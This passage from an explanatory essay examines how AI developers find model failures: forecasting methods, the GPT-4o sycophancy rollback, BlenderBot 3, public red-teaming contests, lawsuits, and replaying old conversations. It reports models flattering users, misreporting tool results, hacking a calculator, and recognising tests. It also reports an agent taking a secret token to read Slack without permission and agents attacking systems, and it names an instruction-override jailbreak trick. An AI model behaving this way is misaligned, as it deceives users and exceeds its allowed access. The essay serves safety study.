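Jones and colleagues exploited this unevenness by estimating each query's probability of causing a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as the number of queries increased. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of e⁻⁸, or 0.03 per cent, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent. The exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000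 will have a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent, so a developer can anticipate failures at that scale without having seen one.

The researchers tested the method on requests, written by another model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method requires test queries from the same population as the later ones, so a forecast based on one kind of request doesn't cover a kind that nobody has tried.

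According to Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, targeted searches have a different weakness, which is that they find severe failures without showing how common those failures are. Random sampling measures common failures well but misses rare ones. The paper's method, RareTrap, is designed to find rare, severe failures and estimate how often they occur. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst replies, generates variations on them and repeats the process. If each of five rounds keeps the worst tenth, and half of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.5, or 1 in 200,000.

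Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive replies. Their prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, not questions people had asked. The researchers say the results do not estimate how often these failures would occur in real use.

Both methods also require a developer to specify the failure in advance, for example as a reply above a certain length. They can show how rare a known failure is, but they can't reveal a kind nobody has imagined. Finding a new kind requires someone to examine a model's replies to requests the test team did not plan. Those requests can come from the public, employees or old conversations.

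## What public use has revealed, and what it has cost

In April 2025, OpenAI had its experts and a small group of users try a new version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, before releasing it to everyone. The users liked it, but some of the experts felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' judgment and had to withdraw the update within days of its release.

### The GPT-4o update

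OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made such updates. It had released five major ones since launching GPT-4o in May 2024. Each combined many small post-training changes that staff had tested separately. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like that kind of reply. The weight of each score affects what the model learns.

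The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

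Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the formula for training on ratings shows how such changes can do harm together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out equally likely to answer honestly or flatteringly, and that the honest reply earns a reward 0.5 higher. Training with β = 5 leaves flattery in about 8 per cent of replies. If each of three changes reduces the honest reply's advantage by 0.2, any one of them raises flattery to 18 per cent. All three together give flattery the higher reward and raise it to 62 per cent.

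OpenAI also tested the combined model. Results from its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, were generally good. None of the offline evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Staff who talked to the model worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy. Users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call.

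OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the model's sycophancy clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions placed before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to the company, the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither that post nor the company's later one estimates how many people acted on bad advice during those days.

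Testing before release could probably have found this fault. Sharma and colleagues published ways to measure sycophancy in 2023, and after the withdrawal OpenAI said it was adding such measurements to its release process. The public exposed the problem quickly, but it was a known kind of problem that OpenAI had not required its staff to test for.

### How approval hid the fault

OpenAI judged its A/B tests by aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two replies and patterns of use. It had also used this kind of approval to train the model. If people reward flattery, training on their approval produces more flattery, which then counts as an improvement in a test based on approval.

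More users would not have solved this. Suppose that 60 per cent of users approve of the honest version and 63 per cent approve of the flattering one. With 1,000 people in each group, OpenAI might miss the difference. With 100,000 in each, it would almost certainly detect the difference and have a stronger reason to release the flattering version. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct the mistake of treating approval as a measure of good advice. Cheng and colleagues' experiments later showed the same conflict between what people rate highly and what helps them.

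Users also helped to expose the fault after release, because they could complain in words. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, but not whether it was true or whether they would still be glad of it a week later. Someone may enjoy one compliment but become suspicious after the tenth. In its first post, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company needed someone to read the reports from users and expert testers, and to give them enough weight to stop a release.

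### BlenderBot 3

Meta had made a detailed case for public testing in August 2022, when it opened a demonstration of BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The chatbot had 175 billion weights and could search the internet. Meta argued in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational scenario" by themselves. Most published conversations came from paid annotators, who could not reflect the diversity of the outside world.

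Users could mark a reply as good or bad and say what was wrong with it. Meta planned to train the chatbot on this feedback, release it again and look for further mistakes. Since some users would try to teach it to be abusive, as Tay's users had, the researchers developed methods to ignore suspicious feedback or give it less weight.

BlenderBot 3 made offensive remarks within days of its release. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said the remarks were painful to see but that public demonstrations were important for closing the gap between research systems and usable products (Fortune, 2022). Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, flagging 0.11 per cent as inappropriate, 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off-topic. Meta had earlier counted 0.16 per cent of replies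 as rude or inappropriate.

Users probably flagged only a small share of the bad replies. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes 353,000 conversations that users of the demonstration agreed to share. About 30 per cent of these users provoked the chatbot or sent toxic messages, although Meta had made everyone promise not to provoke it. Paid raters judged 0.6 per cent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4 per cent in hostile ones. If users in both groups received the same number of replies on average, the overall rate would be about 1.1 per cent, seven to ten times the rates that users reported. The comparison is rough, because the conversations were not the same and paid raters may be stricter. Rudeness is easy to notice, so users are likely to report less visible faults even more rarely.

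Meta warned at launch that BlenderBot 3 could be offensive, so it did not need public use to learn this. Public use did supply a large collection of real conversations. The next version, trained on them, gave replies that raters considered good 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues report that problems remained, and that people find it harder to give useful feedback as models outperform them in more areas. A user who can recognise an insult may not be able to tell whether a legal citation is real.

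### Public red-teaming events

Meta asked its users not to provoke the chatbot, but public red-teaming events invite people to do so. The first large one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, they held 17,469 conversations, and the participants included 220 community college students. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, and ITPro Today reported the success rates.

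| What contestants tried to get from a model | Successful submissions (%) |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76 |
| False statements about geography | 61 |
| A hidden card number or administrator access | more than 50 |
| False statements about the law | 45 |
| Praise for a minority group but not for a majority group | 40 |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24 |
| An excuse for a human rights violation | 20 |

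These figures do not show how often the models failed in ordinary use. Contestants made one submission for every six or seven conversations, and presumably chose the conversations they thought had worked.

Familiar tricks did badly. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts, which implies a success rate below about 0.5 per cent if the attempts were independent. Questions containing a false assumption worked much better. When a contestant asked how being the world's biggest iron producer affected Qatar, a model described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. Hofstadter had already obtained nonsense from GPT-3 by asking nonsensical questions, so a private tester could have tried this. The event added a comparison across eight models, which suggested that a mistaken user was more likely to get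 a bad answer than someone using a well-known trick.

The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), similarly concludes that people often tell a chatbot their opinions and personal details, and may unintentionally lead it to say what they want to hear. The models usually matched the harmfulness of the user's message, which supports the view that they reflect the person talking to them, though in a few cases they calmed the exchange. Some systems had little safety training and others had additional filters, but the published data did not identify each model's maker, so outsiders cannot tell which failures came from which kind of system.

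The organisers of a second DEF CON event, in August 2024, asked for documented reports about a single open model, OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the event's emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

Later contests tested agents, which are models that can take actions with software. Gray Swan (2025), a company that hosts such contests online, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded 62,000 times, or in about 3.4 per cent of attempts. They shared $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per success. A later contest tested attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect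 Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of chats.

The participants in that contest averaged about 585 chats each, compared with fewer than eight at DEF CON in 2023. A contest on this scale therefore relies on a few hundred persistent people rather than a sample of the general public. Such contests are suited to finding faults that somebody might exploit on purpose, and they put few people at risk because the participants know what they are doing. They are less suited to finding harm to lonely or ill people, because a contestant can type what a lonely person might write but will not become more isolated by reading the reply.

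### People who did not know they were testers

Before using BlenderBot 3, people had to confirm that they were over 18, that they understood the demonstration was for research and entertainment, and that they knew the chatbot might say false or offensive things. ChatGPT's users received no comparable warning when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail about what had changed.

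Companies often update software without notice, and many users would ignore a notice anyway, but a change in the standard of advice may be harder to notice than a moved button. Someone who asked about a business plan before and after the update could have taken the warmer second answer as a sign that the plan had improved. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would sometimes let users volunteer for an "alpha" phase before release.

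Users' consent would not cover everyone at risk. Field (2026), in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*, reported 30 further lawsuits in September 2026 over a shooting at a Canadian school that February. Surviving teachers, staff and students allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the attacker. If they are right, the conversations harmed people who took no part in them, and a warning shown to the attacker could not have obtained those people's consent.

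### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes its estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer reports that a further 0.15 per cent of users expressed suicidal intent and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

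The estimates count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, so any product with this many users will reach people who have them. A laboratory could not have measured these shares without real conversations.

They also show why average approval is a poor measure of whether vulnerable people are safe. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If all seven switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, which the company could not distinguish from chance. Some of these users might approve of a harmful reply, since a person with a delusion may welcome agreement.

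Journalists reported such cases before OpenAI published its estimates. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) responded to an article by Kashmir Hill about chatbot answers that had sent people "spiraling". OpenAI then worked with more than 170 experts to improve its chatbot's replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent on prompts about psychosis, and from 77 to 91 per cent on prompts about suicide.

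Once OpenAI had suitable tests, it could measure the fault and reduce it considerably. Psychiatrists could have helped to write such tests years earlier. OpenAI's defence is that the use was new. It wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before and had not made a primary focus. That explains why the company lacked good tests at first. But a developer learns little from conversations with vulnerable people until somebody examines them, and ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when the estimates appeared.

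### Faults that take months to appear

OpenAI monitored the April update for two days before concluding something was wrong. Two days is too short to reveal a harm that builds up slowly in one person, however many people use the model. A thousand people who use a model for two days provide 2,000 days of use, but none of them has used it for three months.

Frequent updates make such harm harder to trace. With five major updates in a year, a person who deteriorates over six months may have talked to three versions of the same model. A developer would need to follow that person across versions to learn which change, if any, had contributed.

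Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing OpenAI, announced three more lawsuits in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs allege that several months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. If the allegations are true, a test of single replies could easily have missed the harm, because each reply might have seemed acceptable on its own.

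Some harms alleged to have built up over time would have been easier to find. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit alleging that GPT-4o planned how a woman would stop taking her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model had since been discontinued. The claims are unproven. A tester could have checked whether the model would produce such a plan by asking for one in a single message.

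### The lawsuits

The number of lawsuits had grown considerably by mid-October 2026. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists earlier ones, including a 2025 suit by Matt and Maria Raine, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that any cause lay in factors including misuse and "unforeseeable use". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week.

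The states allege that ChatGPT's agreeable manner makes it reinforce dangerous beliefs and give harmful medical advice. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, they also say that the risks to teenagers were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled users about how adequate its safety testing was. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that dozens of private suits are also under way and that the states have not proved their allegations in court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

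The dispute over foreseeability resembles the dispute over public testing. Peter Lee argued after Tay that a developer could not fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes. If the states are right, OpenAI could have predicted at least some of these harms without waiting for people to suffer them. If OpenAI is right that the use was unforeseeable, the cases would support Lee's premise, but they would also show how much harm a mistake can do.

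### The cost of waiting

Defenders of public release reply that withholding a system delays both its benefits and the lessons that would make it safer. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the answers, but if a small share of those people get useful help they could not get elsewhere, a long delay would also harm people. People harmed by a delay are harder to identify than the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, because nobody knows what advice they would have received.

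BlenderBot 3 fits this defence well. Meta warned adults before they took part, and the known harm was mostly offence. The conversations improved the next version, and it would have been hard to collect such varied ones from paid annotators.

The defence is much weaker for the GPT-4o update. Users already had the previous version, so a delay would only have made them wait for the new one's improvements. A few days spent measuring sycophancy might have prevented the release. OpenAI learned from the episode to give more weight to its expert testers, but those testers had expressed their unease before the launch.

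OpenAI needed real use to discover how many people in distress talked to ChatGPT and how they wrote. But it could have asked psychiatrists what a good reply to a delusion looks like before the public was harmed. Delaying a release by a few weeks would have taught the company little about harm that builds up over months, unless it had also arranged for informed volunteers to use the model for that long and tracked how they were doing.

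## Whether public use can be simulated or limited

A developer could avoid some of these problems if it could see how a new model treats people before the public uses it. It can have the model answer messages that people sent to an older model, or have another model simulate users. If neither is realistic enough, it can let a small group use the new model and monitor that use closely.

### How Deployment Simulation works

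In June 2026, OpenAI published its method for replaying old conversations, which it calls Deployment Simulation. The steps are simple.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's answer.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Have other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
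5. After release, apply the same counting procedure to real conversations and compare the rates.

The people who wrote the messages never see the new replies, so a harmful reply does not reach them.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

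The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new predictions. The main results use the new predictions, which were made after the public had the model but were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

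To score a forecast, the researchers divided the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller:

error = max(predicted/real, real/predicted).

A perfect forecast scores 1. The median error was 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The table gives other examples in cases per 100,000 replies.

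| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

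The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. But the replay also predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, and the real rate rose two and a half times. A company relying on this forecast would have had no warning of a harm to vulnerable users.

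OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with replays in 13 cases, across three releases, where a rate of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7.

The evidence that replays better predict the rates themselves is weaker. The replay forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat those based on difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13). The revised replay forecasts did, but after seeing the results the researchers found an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. Correcting it weakened the replays' advantage (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

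To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared that replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, where any difference had to come from a change in what people typed. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, and without those the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For this release, at least, the old conversations were a fairly good substitute for the new ones, and OpenAI could improve its forecasts more by fixing the simulation than by learning how people would talk to the new model.

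The researchers showed only in hindsight that an audit of replays would have caught calculator hacking. The behaviour was also fairly common, so this is limited evidence that an audit would find others.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts published with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, such as 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation had improved by then, and a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced that model's real rates with a median error of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the procedure so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Published forecasts make a company more accountable only if it later measures the outcome in the same way, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-5.5.

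### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that a model is less likely to take them for a test. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model deceives its user in 10 per cent of conversations it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test, the developer will measure a rate of 1 per cent. Even if it also mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in actual use will be about 9.6 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 1 per cent figure without correcting it.

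One of the better arguments for public use is that real users are not a test that a model can learn to spot. Williams and colleagues examined whether replays share this advantage by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking it to label each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For traditional tests, including programming problems and mathematics competitions, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. Many of these were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

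A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its conduct. These signs appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 per cent of one group of tests for reward hacking or scheming and 26.8 per cent of another. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. A reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' work suggests that such thoughts can arise when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

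### Replaying work done with tools

Assistants increasingly edit files, search networks and run programs, which makes their sessions harder to replay. A developer can seldom rebuild every file and website that the original session used. If the developer instead connected an unreleased model to live systems, the model could delete real files or leak real data during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool calls, and it could read network services but not change them. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without these resources, the judge picked the simulated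 one as real 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had all of them, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of 54,218 internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A tester writing questions about honesty might never have thought of a task like that.

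Astra was better at detecting a simulation than GPT-5.2 had been in ordinary chats. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. The judge picked Astra's simulated continuation as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this removes only awareness stated in the reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there. The close match between real and replayed chats for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for stronger models or for work with tools.

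### What a replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues suggest measuring failures rarer than OpenAI's limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages by sampling more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the imbalance. If risky conversations were 100 times as likely to enter the sample, each failure among them would count for a hundredth as much. But no sample of old conversations will help if a new ability creates a failure that none of them can trigger.

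Users also change their habits. People who know that a model can't manage their e-mail don't ask it to, so its conversations contain few such requests that could be used to test a better model.

A replay also tests only one reply at a time. The previous replies come from the old model, so the new model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In the earlier invented example of a help desk and a quarrel, one hostile reply made the next much more likely. If the old model had given nine polite replies to a polite user, the new model's tenth reply would be hostile about 0.1 per cent of the time in a replay. If the new model had written all ten, the tenth would be hostile about 1.1 per cent of the time, because some of its conversations would already have become quarrels.

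The replay includes what the person typed in response to the old model. This may matter little for most of the behaviours OpenAI tracks, since simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. It could matter more when a model gradually encourages a delusion, because nobody knows what the same person would have typed after weeks with the new model.

The method also depends on past conversations with the public. OpenAI can replay hundreds of thousands of chats because many people used its earlier models, including some with faults that it found only after release. A company with no users has nothing of its own to replay, and neither does an established company with an entirely new kind of product. Replaying chats can reduce what a developer has to learn from each new release, but it can't replace the first release.

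### Audits with public conversations

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations without their names. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three later models.

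With WildChat, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar misconduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance.

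In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that WildChat messages prompted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use had. People wrote those messages more than a year before GPT-5.1 existed, so ordinary questions were enough to produce the fault, without users adapting to the model. This result supports the rival view about the cause of the failure and weakens the case for finding such failures through a new public release.

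The old chats were much less useful for behaviour involving tools or longer tasks. In the six categories most closely tied to such work, Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the others. Such ratios can be extreme when a behaviour hardly appears in one of the two samples, but the weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. An auditor who wants to know how an agent will behave after three hours in somebody's files needs records of such long sessions, which users may be less willing to publish.

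### Models that play users

Unlike a recorded message, a model that plays the user can respond to whatever the new model says. Anthropic's Petri, an automated auditing tool from 2025, works this way. A researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user, simulates the responses of any tools and steers the conversation over several turns. A judge model then scores the result. To test for flattery, the auditor could present a reasonable business plan and make it a little worse with each message.

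OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models respond to people who show signs of mental illness, emotional dependence or self-harm. The conversations adapt to the model's answers, so they can expose faults that emerge only in long exchanges. OpenAI deliberately made the simulated users difficult and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the tests can help a developer find faults but not estimate how many people will encounter them.

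Sheahan and Carroll's work indirectly compares simulated users with real ones. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 real user messages from WildChat, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, which simulates users. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way, even though WildChat contains mostly short everyday chats and Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception or undermining oversight.

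Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case they measure serious misconduct less well than people suppose. The researchers don't know which is right. They also admit that an OpenAI judge model may favour other OpenAI models. Their check with o3 gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

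Neither explanation requires Petri's users to resemble real people. A driving examiner and an insurance company might rank the same drivers similarly, even though a driving test is very different from ordinary driving. The studies that found simulated people too alike and too consistent are more relevant to how well models imitate people, but they covered surveys and experiments, so they don't show how large the problem is in conversation.

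A simulator could imitate individual users convincingly and still miss some kinds of user. Suppose it writes 10,000 conversations and a judge can't tell any of them from a real one. The simulated users could still all be patient, articulate people who explain what they want. If one real user in a thousand types in fragments while drunk or frightened, and the simulator never imitates such a user, a larger simulation won't show how the model treats that person. Judging conversations one at a time can't detect the omission. A developer would have to compare the whole collection with a sample of real conversations, and would still need a source for that sample.

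Simulated surroundings can also make a result hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to simulate the tools in difficult cybersecurity tasks for Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it more explicitly. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised the simulation, the trials would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in actual use. The institute had not yet established how far the attacks depended on that recognition.

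### Limited use before public use

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that restricted internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures its tests missed. This supports testing models in realistic use more than testing them in public, since the users were employees who could report a fault to the team responsible and stop using the model the same day.

Employees are a poor sample for finding failures that depend on who the user is. A few hundred engineers who ask for help with code won't reveal how a model answers a lonely teenager. OpenAI similarly treats its replays of internal work as evidence mainly about risks inside the company. To learn how a model responds to other people, a developer would need volunteers of different ages and backgrounds who know that the model is new.

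Such a group wouldn't need to be enormous. If 10,000 volunteers each sent ten messages a day, they would produce 700,000 in a week, about as many conversations as OpenAI sampled after GPT-5.4's release. A fault that occurred once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times. Choosing the volunteers is difficult, because people who sign up to try a new model are likely to be more confident with technology than those who don't, and the people most at risk may be the least suitable to recruit.

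Testing a model privately can still put outsiders at risk if the model can act on the internet. In July 2026, during a security evaluation that didn't involve the public, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and evaluation.

### Staged access in late 2026

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra. Under the company's new rules, models of this kind had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could use them as coding agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release on 3 September. The company had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected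 systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore extended its internal monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

Broad release gave some users more abilities than others. With GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI had already arranged to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders. OpenAI specified that Astra's results on tests of writing software exploits reflected a special level of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default version. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the market analysis firm Futurum Group, mentions comparable restrictions at Anthropic, under the name Glasswing, and at Google, which gives vetted defenders access to its Flash Cyber model.

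Under these arrangements, the public tests the default version with its safeguards. Public conversations can show whether the safeguards block harmless requests or let dangerous ones through, but they reveal little about how the model behaves when a security team uses it with fewer restrictions. Developers have to learn that from the vetted teams and from their own tests. After Tay, Peter Lee recommended testing with many people in public forums, but developers have chosen a small number of known users for the abilities they consider most dangerous.
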